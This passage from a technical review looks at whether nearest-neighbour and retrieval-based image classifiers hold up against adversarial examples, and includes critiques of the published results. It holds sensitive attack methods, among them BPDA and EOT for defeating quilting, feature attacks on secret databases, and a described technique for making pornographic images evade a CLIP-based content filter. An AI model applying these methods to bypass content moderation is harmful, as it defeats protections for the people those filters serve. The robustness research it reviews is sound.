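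The attack selects a nearby wrong class and takes the 75 training images of that class whose first-layer features are closest to the query's. It then uses up to 400 gradient steps to raise the smoothed votes of these images in all layers together. To save time, it fixes η for each layer at the average distance from a training image to its k-th neighbour, instead of searching for neighbours again after every step. The experimenters used the smoothing only to find the perturbation and measured success on the real DkNN.

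A DkNN rebuilt for MNIST with the original network design and k = 75 classified 98.83% of clean images correctly. Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 17.44% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 and to zero at 0.3. Papernot and McDaniel's feature-matching attack reduced accuracy only to 88.91% at the 0.2 limit, so the earlier adaptive test had greatly overstated the method's robustness.

In one example, the attack changed the label of a 6 to a 5. Most of the neighbours in the first layer were still 6s, but nearly all of those in the last layer were 5s. A majority of the neighbours across all the layers was enough for the attack to succeed, although Papernot and McDaniel had expected an attacker to need control of every layer.

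Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked a classifier that takes a vote among the 75 nearest neighbours in raw pixels. Its accuracy fell only from 95.74% to 85.14% at the 0.2 limit. The 85.14% may be too high, because in tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, 1-NN on pixels lost more accuracy under changes half as large. Still, the gap between 85% and 17% suggests that comparing features instead of pixels raised clean accuracy by three points but made the classifier much less robust.

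### Does credibility catch the attack?

Papernot and Frosst (2019), in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, replied that accuracy alone is the wrong test because the system can reject an attack image if its wrong label has low credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner's measurements partly support this argument. Successful attacks at the 0.2 limit had an average credibility of 0.10, compared with 0.66 for clean digits.

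The credibility scores of clean and attacked digits overlap considerably, which the averages don't show. A cut-off of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy to 91.15%, within the roughly ten-point loss that calibration allows, but 28% of the successful attacks at strength 0.2 and 43% of those at 0.3 still passed. The attack caused wrong labels for about 83% of the digits at 0.2 and all of them at 0.3, so the system would accept a wrong label for roughly 23% and 43% of all attacked digits.

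This attack was designed to find small perturbations, not to raise credibility, so an attacker who aimed for high credibility would probably do better. When Sitawarin and Wagner allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 size of about 3.5, accuracy fell to 0.59% and the average credibility of the successful attacks rose to 0.38.

Papernot and Frosst also objected that some of the perturbed digits were ambiguous, such as 3s with their loops closed into 8s. This is a fair objection to the ℓ2 attack, since perturbations that large can make digits ambiguous to people. It applies less to the ℓ∞ attacks that produced the 28% and 43% figures, because those attacks usually spread faint changes over the whole picture and left the digit recognisable. Credibility is a useful warning sign, and Sitawarin and Wagner agree that it detects attacks better than a network's own confidence does. But it missed too many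 attacks to serve as a defence by itself, even on MNIST, one of the easiest image collections.

### Neighbours in more robust features

Since the weakness lies in the features, one remedy is to train a network whose features move less. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, applied adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations and then let the 75 nearest training images in a single layer vote. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these results:

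| Training | Label from | Clean accuracy | Average ℓ2 change needed | Accuracy at ℓ2 size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Network | 92.99% | 0.21 | 0.18% |
| Ordinary | Neighbours | 93.01% | 0.14 | 0.01% |
| Adversarial | Network | 80.45% | 1.24 | 49.24% |
| Adversarial | Neighbours | 79.45% | 2.30 | 63.70% |

The vote made the classifier slightly easier to fool when it used ordinary features, and helped only after adversarial training. Measurements on MNIST suggest that this is because adversarial training makes features less sensitive to pixel changes. On average, a very small pixel change could move the ordinary network's features by up to 26 times as much as the pixels, but by less than twice as much after adversarial training. This multiplier is a local version of the factor L, which shrinks the margin when images are compared by features instead of pixels.

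The gain from the vote, from 1.24 to 2.30, is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two figures come from different attacks. The experimenters used CW on the network and a version of their own attack on the neighbours, and they acknowledge that their attack probably doesn't find the smallest perturbation. For example, an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ changes seemed very robust to their attack until a slow search that uses only the returned labels found perturbations averaging about 2.0. They report this cross-check for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10.

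They also built a version with a provable guarantee. If a network never increases the distance between two images, so that L is at most 1, the pixel-distance guarantee carries over to 1-NN on its features. On MNIST, however, the guarantee was weaker on features than on pixels. The average guaranteed ℓ2 size fell from 0.96 on raw pixels to 0.86 in the first layer and 0.39 in the deepest layer tested, while clean accuracy rose by less than one point.

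*Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (Wang, Chen and Hero, 2021) describes DAEkNN, which also starts from an adversarially trained network but searches both the clean training images and adversarial versions of them, all stored with their true labels. A perturbed image of a panda can therefore be matched with other perturbed images of pandas. The neighbours from each set vote on the label, and the set whose neighbours are closer to the query gets more weight.

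For CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, they reported:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DkNN on an ordinary network | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| Adversarially trained network alone | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| DAEkNN without adversarial training | 85.96% | 13.10% |
| DAEkNN without adversarial neighbours | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| DAEkNN | 78.44% | 50.48% |

Most of the improvement over DkNN comes from adversarial training, and the adversarial neighbours add less than four points. The network alone is a weak baseline, because it was trained on perturbations half as large as those in the test.

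The choice of attack is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on the network's own loss and did not target the neighbours. This still reduced DkNN's accuracy to nearly zero, which shows that an attack on the network can also change the neighbours found in its deeper layers. But DAEkNN's 50.48% remains an upper estimate until someone tests it with an attack on the neighbours' vote, like Sitawarin and Wagner's.

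### Defect detection with DINOv2

The same weakness appears in a newer use of neighbour search, the inspection of manufactured goods. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) studied AnomalyDINO, which needs only one to 16 photographs of flawless products as its reference database. It takes its features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained without labels, and does not train it further.

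AnomalyDINO divides a photograph into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 1,024 patches for a square photograph at the resolution tested. For each patch, it measures the distance in feature space to the most similar patch in the reference photographs. The anomaly score, used to judge whether a product looks defective, is the average of the highest 1% of these distances, so it depends on about ten patches.

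Khan and Krawczyk measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective product scores higher than a randomly chosen flawless one. Guessing gives 50%. They trained a simple linear classifier to recognise defective patches from DINOv2 features, and used its gradient only to compute the perturbations. On MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial photographs, a single FGSM step of 8/255 lowered AUROC from 97.55% to 59.68% with four reference photographs. With 16, AUROC fell about as much, from 98.29% to 61.06%.

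They used the substitute classifier because, in their view, nearest-neighbour search rules out computing a gradient directly. That is true when the neighbours vote on a label, but AnomalyDINO returns the distance to the closest stored patch. This distance changes smoothly as the query moves, except where another patch becomes the closest, so an attacker could follow its gradient without a substitute. Their one-step attack was therefore far weaker than the strongest possible attack, and they list attacks on the distances themselves as future work.

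They also proposed a warning signal that resembles credibility. They used some labelled test photographs to convert each anomaly score into a probability that the product is defective. With four references, the attack pushed these probabilities towards 50%. Their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 0.69 here, rose from 0.10 to 0.51. A system could flag such uncertain cases, but the attack was not designed to avoid uncertainty. An attack that pushed the score further past the midpoint would lower the entropy again.

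A 2026 revision of the study uses a stronger attack, in which a small trained network called DistanceProbe supplies the gradient for 20 steps of PGD. With four references, AUROC on MVTec-AD fell from 97.5% to 25.8%. An AUROC this far below 50% means attacked photographs of defective products usually scored lower than attacked photographs of flawless ones.

The revision adds two repairs, neither of which retrains DINOv2. PatchShift moves each test photograph by a random number of pixels, which changes how the perturbation falls across the patches. FeaturePurifier is a small network trained to turn altered features back into clean ones. It learns from pairs of features from the reference photographs, one clean and the other altered by an attack or random noise. With both repairs, AUROC under the 20-step attack was 76.2%. Larger versions of DINOv2 did worse, at 68.0% and 69.8%, which Khan and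 Krawczyk attribute to the additional layers amplifying small changes.

The repaired detector scored 93.6% under an ℓ2 attack, but that test was much easier. The attack was limited to an ℓ2 size of 64/255, or about 0.25, whereas changing every value of a 448-by-448-pixel photograph by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 24. Under the ℓ∞ attack, results varied widely between products. With one reference photograph, the repaired detector scored 99.7% on leather but only 27.0% on screws. With four references, an adaptive attack lowered its overall AUROC from 76.2% to 67.1%, so a flawless product would score higher than a defective one about a third of the time.

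## Searching billions of web images for the query's neighbours

DkNN and the methods that followed it compare the query with labelled training images. Dubey and colleagues, at Facebook's AI research laboratory, instead searched web collections of up to 50 billion images. Their system retrieves the 50 stored images that most resemble the query and averages the classifier's predictions for them, without classifying the query itself.

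### From the query to a label

The system works as follows:

1. In advance, run the classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, on every image in the database. Store its output for each, which is a list of 1,000 probabilities, one per class.
2. When a query arrives, compute its features and find the 50 stored images whose features are closest.
3. Look up the stored predictions for these 50 images and take a weighted average.
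4. Return the class with the highest average probability.

The classifier supplies the predictions for the stored images, so they need no human labels, which makes a database of billions possible. The classifier also needs no retraining. But its ordinary mistakes go into the database too, and it mislabels about a quarter of unmodified ImageNet test images.

Dubey and colleagues compared four kinds of database:

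| Database | Images | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training set | 1.3 million | Photographs from the 1,000 classes |
| YFCC-100M | 100 million | A public collection from the photo site Flickr |
| Task-related web images | Up to 1 billion | Public social-media pictures with a hashtag that matches an ImageNet class |
| Random web images | Up to 50 billion | Public social-media pictures chosen at random |

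The features came from the same ResNet-50. The earliest of the four layers they tried produces 256 × 56 × 56, or 802,816, numbers per image, and the latest produces 100,352. They averaged these over regions of the picture and compressed the result to 256 numbers. At four bytes per number, the features for a billion images take up about a terabyte. For the 50 billion random images, they used a more heavily compressed version of the latest layer's features.

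### Weighting the neighbours

Many web images show something outside the 1,000 classes. When such an image is among the neighbours, the classifier usually spreads its probability over many classes, so its prediction is of little use. Dubey and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the 50 predictions, the simplest of which weights them all equally.

The entropy rule gives more weight to confident predictions. If C is the number of classes and s_c is the probability of class c, the weight is

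w = |log C + Σ s_c log s_c|

The sum is the negative of the entropy, which reaches its maximum of log C when all classes are equally likely. With four classes, log C is 1.39. A neighbour predicted as (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has a sum of −0.17 and a weight of about 1.22. A uniform prediction, with 0.25 for every class, has a sum of −1.39 and a weight of 0.

The diversity rule compares the highest probability, ŝ₁, with each of the next 20:

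w = (ŝ₁ − ŝ₂)³ + (ŝ₁ − ŝ₃)³ + … + (ŝ₁ − ŝ₂₁)³

With 1,000 classes, the two rules treat an undecided prediction very differently:

| Prediction for the neighbour | Entropy weight | Diversity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of one class | 6.91 | 20 |
| Split evenly between two classes | 6.21 | 2.38 |
| Spread evenly over all 1,000 classes | 0 | 0 |

With a billion task-related images, the diversity rule worked best in the grey-box test described below, with 46.2% accuracy compared with 42.9% for the entropy rule and 41.5% for equal weights. This may be because it gives less weight to ambiguous neighbours. If the classifier finds a neighbour equally likely to be a golden retriever or a labrador, that neighbour gets nine tenths of the full weight under the entropy rule, but only about an eighth under the diversity rule.

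With the ImageNet training set as the database, the choice of rule changed this accuracy by only 0.1 points. The classifier was trained on every image in that set, and each image belongs to one of the 1,000 classes, so the classifier is probably confident about nearly every neighbour.

Averaging the neighbours' class probabilities also worked slightly better than having each neighbour vote for its most likely class. Dubey and colleagues measured 46.2% accuracy with averaging and 43.7% with voting.

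### Results on ImageNet

The main tests used PGD with a normalised ℓ2 size of 0.06. In an image of medium brightness, this typically changes a pixel value by about 8/255, twice the usual ImageNet limit. The attacker computed the perturbation on the defender's own ResNet-50 in the grey-box test and on the smaller ResNet-18 in the black-box test. Neither attack took the search into account.

The last column divides grey-box accuracy by clean accuracy:

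| Database | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box | Share kept in grey-box test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5% |
| 50 billion random images | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% | 63% |
| 1 billion task-related images | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% | 68% |
| YFCC-100M | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% | 50% |
| ImageNet training set | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% | 61% |

With a billion task-related images, the defence raised grey-box accuracy from 3.8% to 46.2% but lowered clean accuracy by eight percentage points. Bunzel found a similar average loss for adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

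Moving from the ImageNet training set to a billion web images raised grey-box accuracy by nearly 18 points, but it also raised clean accuracy by 21. The share of accuracy that survived the attack, shown in the last column, rose only from 61% to 68%, and with YFCC-100M it was lower than with the much smaller ImageNet set. A larger database therefore helps mostly because its neighbours give better labels in general. The attack still moves the query away from its proper neighbours nearly as often as it does with a smaller database.

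Without a defence, perturbations computed on ResNet-18 (the black-box attack) fooled ResNet-50 almost as often as perturbations computed on ResNet-50 itself (the grey-box attack). With the defence, the black-box attack did much less damage: accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 46.2% under the grey-box attack. This is probably because the search uses features from ResNet-50, and an attack that changes that network's label also shifts its features, as happened with DkNN. Dubey and colleagues suggest making the network that computes the features less similar to the classifier.

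They also compared their system with earlier defences. In the grey-box test, the closest was a crop ensemble, which averages the classifier's predictions over several crops of the query. It scored 45.6%, only 0.6 points below the billion-image search, without using a database. A retrieval-augmented network, tested with the smaller ResNet-18, scored 25.9%. In the black-box test, image quilting, which rebuilds the query from clean patches, scored 61.8%, higher than the billion-image search.

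A high rank in this comparison is weak evidence of security. Wiyatno and colleagues list image quilting among the defences that other researchers bypassed in 2018. They also report that adversarial logit pairing, another method in the comparison, failed once the attacker ran enough rounds of PGD.

### Database size, layers and neighbours

When Dubey and colleagues varied the number of task-related images, accuracy rose by a roughly fixed number of percentage points with each doubling. The pattern held for several perturbation sizes, and they report similar trends under the FGSM and Carlini–Wagner attacks in their supplement. Going from one million to one billion images takes about ten doublings, so achieving the same gain again would require a trillion images.

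The 50-billion-image database doesn't show whether the trend continues because, besides being larger than the others, it has more compressed features and random images. At equal database sizes, task-related images gave one to four points more than random ones. This advantage and the better features together let one billion images beat 50 billion.

Later work confirms that a larger database improves clean accuracy. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues built a similar system at Google DeepMind with features from DINOv2 (*Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, 2024). Like the Facebook system, it used a classifier to label web images, and its error on ImageNet was still falling when the database reached a billion images.

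Better features can replace a great deal of data, however. With only the ImageNet training set as the database, Geirhos and colleagues reached 83.5% clean accuracy, compared with 47.1% in the 2019 experiments. Their smallest version of DINOv2 needed all 1.28 million training images to match the accuracy that a version about 14 times larger reached with roughly 70,000. When they gave the query and its 50 labelled neighbours to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that accepts both images and text, accuracy rose to 88.5%. Neighbour search therefore classifies ordinary pictures well, but these experiments didn't include adversarial examples.

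Dubey and colleagues found that features from later layers generally gave higher accuracy, but accuracy with features from earlier layers fell less as the perturbation grew. Earlier features are closer to raw pixels and, like pixels but to a lesser degree, are stable but crude. The main experiments used the last of the four layers.

Using more neighbours also helped, up to about 50. A set of only ten can easily include several misleading images. Images beyond the first 50 resemble the query less and add little.

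### Two attacks on the search

Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks on their own defence. In both, the attacker imitates the defender's search by finding the 50 images in a database that are closest to the clean query. The attacker then uses these images to compute the perturbation, again in ten rounds.

The prediction attack extends ordinary PGD. At each round, it adds up two kinds of gradient:

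∇L(h(x), y) + 0.05 × Σ ∇L(h(x′), y)

Here x is the query, y its correct label, h the classifier, L the loss, and x′ runs over the 50 neighbours. The attacker works out how the pixels of each neighbour would have to change for the classifier to mislabel it, and applies the combined change to the query. This attack is indirect. It leaves the stored images and their predictions unchanged, so it can succeed only if the altered query happens to retrieve different images.

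The feature attack aims at the search itself. It changes the query so as to increase

Σ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²

where g computes the features. The query moves away from its 50 original neighbours, and the search returns other images instead.

The defence offered only limited robustness against these attacks when the attacker had the defender's database of a billion images, the classifier and the feature network. Even this result probably overstates its robustness. The feature attack only pushes the query away from the right neighbours, whereas Sitawarin and Wagner's attack on DkNN pulled it towards images of a particular wrong class. Their attack also ran for up to 400 steps, compared with ten rounds here.

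In further experiments, the attacker had only a random sample of the defender's 500 million images. The larger the sample, the lower the defence's accuracy under the feature attack. But a larger sample also contains more of the defender's images, so this test doesn't separate the effect of size from that of overlap. In a second test, both sides had 500 million images, and only the share they had in common varied. Accuracy fell rapidly as this share grew, but the defence remained effective when the overlap was small.

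### Is a secret database a protection?

From these results, Dubey and colleagues conclude that the defence can be practical even against an attacker who knows how it works. The defender keeps the database secret and can randomise which images it contains, and an outsider would find it hard to assemble the same hundreds of millions of images. The researchers acknowledge that secrecy doesn't protect against an attacker who has access to everything, including the database.

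This argument is now partly out of date. In 2019, few outsiders could search billions of images, but Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) then released *LAION-5B*, a set of links to 5.85 billion captioned web images, with ready-made indices for nearest-neighbour search. A cleaned version with about 5.5 billion images followed in 2024, after the discovery that some links led to suspected child abuse material. An attacker can therefore search a database as large as the defender's, though it may not contain the same images.

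Even databases that different people collect are likely to share some images, because popular pictures appear in many places on the web. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, about 12% of the total. If a defender uses a public collection such as YFCC-100M, the database is not secret at all.

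A more basic objection is that the attacker may not need the database. The formula for the feature attack can be simplified. Let m be the average of the 50 neighbours' features. Then

Σ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² = 50 × ‖g(x) − m‖² + a constant

To check the formula, suppose there are only two neighbours, with the single numbers 0 and 2 as features, and the query's feature is 4. The neighbours' average, m, is then 1. The squared distances from the query to the neighbours are 16 and 4, which add up to 20. The formula gives the same total, with 2 × 3² = 18 from the query's distance to m and a constant 2 from the neighbours' squared distances to m.

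Moving away from 50 neighbours is the same as moving away from one point, their average. To do this, the attacker needs only a reasonable estimate of where the defender's images lie in feature space, not the images themselves. Images that resemble the clean query should lie near the query's features, which anyone with the feature network can compute.

An attacker can also get a fair estimate of the query's neighbours from a random sample of the defender's images. If the sample contains a tenth of the images, its 50 nearest neighbours will mostly come from the 500 or so images closest to the query in the full database. These may well show the same kind of object as the closest 50.

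This makes the strong effect of overlap in the 2019 experiments somewhat surprising. The short attack may partly explain it. The clean query starts near m, so a small error in the estimate of m can change the initial direction considerably, and ten rounds leave little time to correct it. If so, some of the measured protection came from the weak attack, not from secrecy.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that needs no neighbours. The attack runs 50 rounds of PGD to make the query's features as different as possible from those of the clean image. It uses other images only to calculate an average feature vector, which it subtracts before each comparison. The test task was to use DINOv2 features to find photographs of the same building in a collection from Oxford. The score was mean average precision, which is 100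 when all the matching photographs come first in the results.

On the easy version of the task, the attack lowered the smallest DINOv2 model's score from 82.1 to 0.6 and the largest model's from 85.2 to 7.4. The typical change to each pixel value was about 2.5 steps on the 256-level scale, roughly a third of the change in the Facebook experiments. Retrieval failed almost completely even though the attack did not use the stored photographs.

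That experiment measured which images the search returned, but a classifier might still have obtained a usable label from them. Dubey and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, the neighbours of an adversarial example often led to a closely related wrong label, such as "labrador" for a golden retriever. They argue that the defence can still help in practice in such cases, because an attacker may want an objectionable picture to pass as harmless, and a slightly wrong label doesn't achieve that.

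*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this case. The detector stored 1,500 images, 500 each of harmless, suggestive and pornographic content. It gave a query the class of its nearest neighbour, comparing images by their features from CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and their captions. The attacker knew the network but not the stored images, so collected 16 other harmless pictures. Over 200 rounds, the attack altered a pornographic image to move its features towards those of the 16 pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 (an ℓ∞ limit).

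The attack reduced the share of pornographic images that the detector recognised from 91.6% to 4.2%, and the detector classified 89.0% as harmless. The attack worked because harmless pictures from different collections lie in similar parts of feature space, so the attacker needed only 16 of them to locate the region to aim for. Wiyatno and colleagues had warned in 2019 that the Facebook system might be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

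The test was much smaller than the Facebook system, and a single neighbour decided the label. An average of 50 predictions might be harder to control. But a database of billions has images near almost any point, and an attacker with 200 rounds could aim for one where most of the nearby images belong to the wrong class. The result removes the main reason to expect secrecy to protect the 2019 system, though it doesn't measure how that system would have fared.

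Keeping the feature network secret may be more useful. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public version of DINOv2, then tested them on that version and on modified ones in a ten-class labelling task. Accuracy was 0.2% with the public network, 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning (a low-compute method that adds small trainable components to a network), and 92.4% after further training of the whole network. The Facebook system's higher accuracy against perturbations from ResNet-18 fits this pattern. But these attackers made no special effort to fool an unknown network, so the 92.4% is an upper estimate too.

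The defender can also make the features harder for an attacker to change. When Croce and colleagues replaced CLIP with an adversarially trained version and kept the same stored images, the detector recognised 92.2% of the pornographic images before the attack and 75.0% after it. When the attacker tried to get harmless images classified as pornographic, the share the detector classified correctly fell from 88.6% to 50.6%.

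## Comparing patches: clean fragments and known attack patches

The Facebook system searched billions of whole images because few photographs closely resemble any given query. Small pieces of photographs are much easier to match, since pictures of different things share edges, plain surfaces and simple textures. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) removed adversarial perturbations with image quilting, which rebuilds the query from pieces of clean images, and then classified the rebuilt picture. Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, store pieces of known attacks instead and treat a resemblance to them as a sign of an attack.

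### Rebuilding the query from clean fragments

Quilting was originally a method for generating textures. As a defence, it works as follows:

1. In advance, cut a million fragments of 5 by 5 pixels from randomly chosen places in the ImageNet training images.
2. Divide the query into overlapping squares of the same size. For each square, find the K stored fragments with the most similar pixel values.
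3. Pick one of these K fragments at random and put it in the square's place.
4. Where neighbouring fragments overlap, join them along the line where they differ least, which hides the seams.
5. Classify the rebuilt image.

Every pixel of the rebuilt image comes from a clean photograph. Guo and colleagues expected this to remove the perturbation, because a database of clean fragments is unlikely to contain the patterns found in adversarial images.

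They also expected quilting to resist attackers who know about it, for two reasons. First, like the neighbour searches in earlier sections, the choice of a stored fragment has no useful gradient. Second, the choice is random, so the attacker can't know which image the classifier will receive. Covering an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes at least 2,025 fragments, so with K = 10 there are at least 10^2025 combinations, and the attacker needs one perturbation that works for most of them.

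### Results on ImageNet

The experimenters used the three attacks from the first DkNN tests (FGSM, BIM and CW) and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image towards the estimated position of the nearest class boundary. None of these attacks took quilting into account.

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labeled roughly 30% to 40% of the perturbed images after quilting, but failed on nearly all of them without it. K was 1 in this test, so quilting involved no random choice. Quilting greatly reduced accuracy on clean images, because the network had not been trained on pictures made of fragments.

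Guo and colleagues therefore trained another ResNet-50 on quilted images. The table shows its accuracy against perturbations with a normalised ℓ2 size of 0.06, with K = 10. In the black-box test, the attacker computed the perturbation on the ordinary network. In the grey-box test, the attacker had the retrained network but did not know about the quilting step.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box |
|---|---|---|
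| None | 70.07% | 69.66% |
| FGSM | 65.45% | 39.55% |
| BIM | 65.59% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool | 65.20% | 34.54% |
| CW | 64.11% | 30.51% |

Clean accuracy was about six points below the ordinary network's 76%. The two tests used the same defence and differed only in the network on which the attacker computed the perturbation. Much of the protection in the black-box test therefore came from the attacker using the wrong network, rather than from replacing perturbed pixels.

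### Attacking without the true gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then designed attacks against quilting and other recent defences. They call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it is caused by a defence's design. The cause can be a step with no usable gradient, randomness when the system is in use, or a computation so long that the gradient becomes extremely small or large. Quilting has both randomness and a step with no usable gradient.

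A one-pixel example shows why such a step offers little protection. Suppose the query is a single pixel of brightness 0.43 and the stored fragments have brightness 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Quilting replaces 0.43 with 0.4. If the attacker raises the pixel to 0.44, quilting still returns 0.4, so the classifier's output stays the same. The true gradient is therefore zero, and PGD can't use it to decide which way to change the pixel.

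But quilting returns something close to its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if quilting changed nothing. If the classifier's gradient at 0.4 points towards a brighter pixel, the attacker brightens the original pixel to 0.44, 0.45 and then 0.46. At 0.46 quilting returns 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the classifier receives a different image.

Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With g for the quilting step and f for the classifier's loss, the attacker uses

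∇f(g(x)) ≈ the gradient of f at the point g(x)

The attacker runs the real quilting step to obtain g(x) but ignores it when working out how to change x. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more rounds. The researchers ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 rounds, whereas Guo and colleagues had run BIM for ten.

To deal with the randomness, the attacker quilts the same image several times in each round and averages the gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation. The attacker doesn't need to try all 10^2025 combinations, because the rebuilt images all resemble the query and a perturbation that fools the classifier on a sample of them will probably fool it on most of the others.

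Athalye and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with the network Inception-v3. For each image, they tried to make the classifier return a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Against the strongest of the five image transformations that Guo and colleagues had studied, the attack always succeeded and accuracy fell to 0%. The perturbations had a normalised ℓ2 size of 0.01, a sixth of the size in the table above. Athalye and colleagues give no separate figure for quilting, but report that combining BPDA with averaging circumvents it.

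They add that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the defender carries it out. Protection that depends on this secrecy would be much weaker than Guo and colleagues wanted, since they were looking for defences that still work when the attacker has information about them.

In the original paper's first grey-box test, the accuracy of quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew, which was a warning sign. A larger perturbation gives the attacker more freedom and should succeed more often. If it doesn't, the attack may be unsuited to the defence, so Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the symptoms of obfuscated gradients. They found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from the same 2018 conference, and broke six of the seven completely.

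### How a perturbation survives the match

The attack also shows that clean fragments can carry a perturbation. Quilting must use fragments that look like the query, or the rebuilt image would be useless. If an attacker makes one square slightly brighter, the closest stored fragment may be a slightly brighter one, and the change passes into the rebuilt image. A larger database would reproduce clean images more faithfully, but probably perturbations too.

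Smooth perturbations should survive especially well, since clean photographs contain many smooth areas. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) found in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that such perturbations got past JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels, but did not test quilting.

Even a perfect clean-up step might fail, because a combination of clean parts can itself be an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues found a similar problem with Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Some of the network's own outputs were adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version was less precise, and their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time. This is evidence that projecting a query onto the surface of natural images does not always remove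 a perturbation.

### Adversarial patches are a different threat

The system of Kazoom and colleagues defends against adversarial patches, which are visible. The attacker replaces one region of the image, often a small square, and may change the pixels there by any amount. The patches in *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), for example, are 50 by 50 pixels and cover about 5% of an ImageNet image.

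The usual ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet allows each value to change by up to 4/255, so the total change has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 6.1. A 50×50-pixel patch that changes each of its 7,500 values by 0.3 has an ℓ2 norm of about 26 but leaves 95% of the image untouched. A person can easily see the patch, so the clean and altered images are not near-duplicates. The attack relies on nobody looking at the image, or on people mistaking the patch for a sticker or decoration.

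An attacker can print a patch and place it in a real scene, without access to the digital image. To make the patch work from different angles and in different light, attackers average over many simulated views, the same technique that Athalye and colleagues used against random quilting. According to *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), patches that survive these changes are usually more distinctive and more visible to people. It is therefore reasonable to search for them by appearance, which would be harder for a faint perturbation spread over the whole image because there is little to match.

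### Looking up known attacks

Kazoom and colleagues' method, visual retrieval-augmented generation (VRAG), looks up relevant examples and gives them to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. No part of the method needs further training.

To build the database, they took adversarial patches from three earlier lines of work and pasted each at random positions on ordinary photographs. They divided each resulting image into a grid, such as 5 by 5 cells, and stored CLIP features for the patches and for the cells that contained part of one. The database holds no clean examples. A query then goes through these steps:

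1. Divide the image into a grid and compute the features of each cell.
2. Compare each cell with the stored features by the angle between the vectors. Keep the cells whose similarity (the cosine of this angle) to a stored item is at least 0.77.
3. Retrieve the most similar stored patches and the most similar attacked images.
4. Show these examples to the vision-language model together with the query, and ask whether the query contains an adversarial patch.

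The system reports whether there is a patch, and does not recover the correct label. In the main test, it judged 400 images based on ImageNet-Patch, half of them with a patch, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for 50-pixel patches in the ResNet-50 experiment:

| Vision-language model | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 54.00% | 73.00% | 86.50% |
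| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.00% | 84.00% | 89.25% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 55.50% | 87.75% | 90.50% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 58.50% | 89.75% | 93.75% |

Without examples, the models did little better than guessing. Retrieval alone, which flags any region that resembles a stored patch, scored 59.75%. Combining the models with retrieval worked much better than either alone, and Gemini reached about 99% with patches of 65 by 65 pixels.

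The same table in the paper lists an accuracy of 9.25% for the undefended ResNet-50, but this must be a different measure. The network labels 97.5% of clean images correctly, so it would score nearly 49% on a test set that is half clean even if every patch fooled it.

Another experiment casts some doubt on how much the stored examples matter. A plain instruction without examples scored 58%, and the best prompt, with both patches and attacked images, scored 98%. A third prompt, with instructions to look for irregular regions before deciding, scored 91.25%, although the prompt as printed contains no stored examples. Much of the accuracy may come from the model's ability to detect an odd-looking square when prompted to look for one. Testing the model with randomly chosen examples instead of similar ones would help to settle this.

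The accuracy figures also depend on half of the images being attacked. Suppose that only one image in 1,000 contains a patch, and that Gemini with four examples misclassifies 6.25% of clean images and 6.25% of patched ones. It would raise about 67 false alarms for each patch it caught.

The real-world test used 873 photographs from APRICOT, a collection of printed patches that volunteers photographed in public places. Gemini scored 96.33% with four examples in the 50-pixel condition. This result is harder to interpret because every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so a system that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Braunegg and colleagues suggest adding clean images from another collection for this reason.

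Some of the APRICOT figures also look wrong. The scores of the three models other than Gemini are exactly 2.00 percentage points apart for every patch size and number of examples. Two per cent of 873 photographs is 17.46 photographs, so the scores can't all be direct counts from that set.

### New patches and informed attackers

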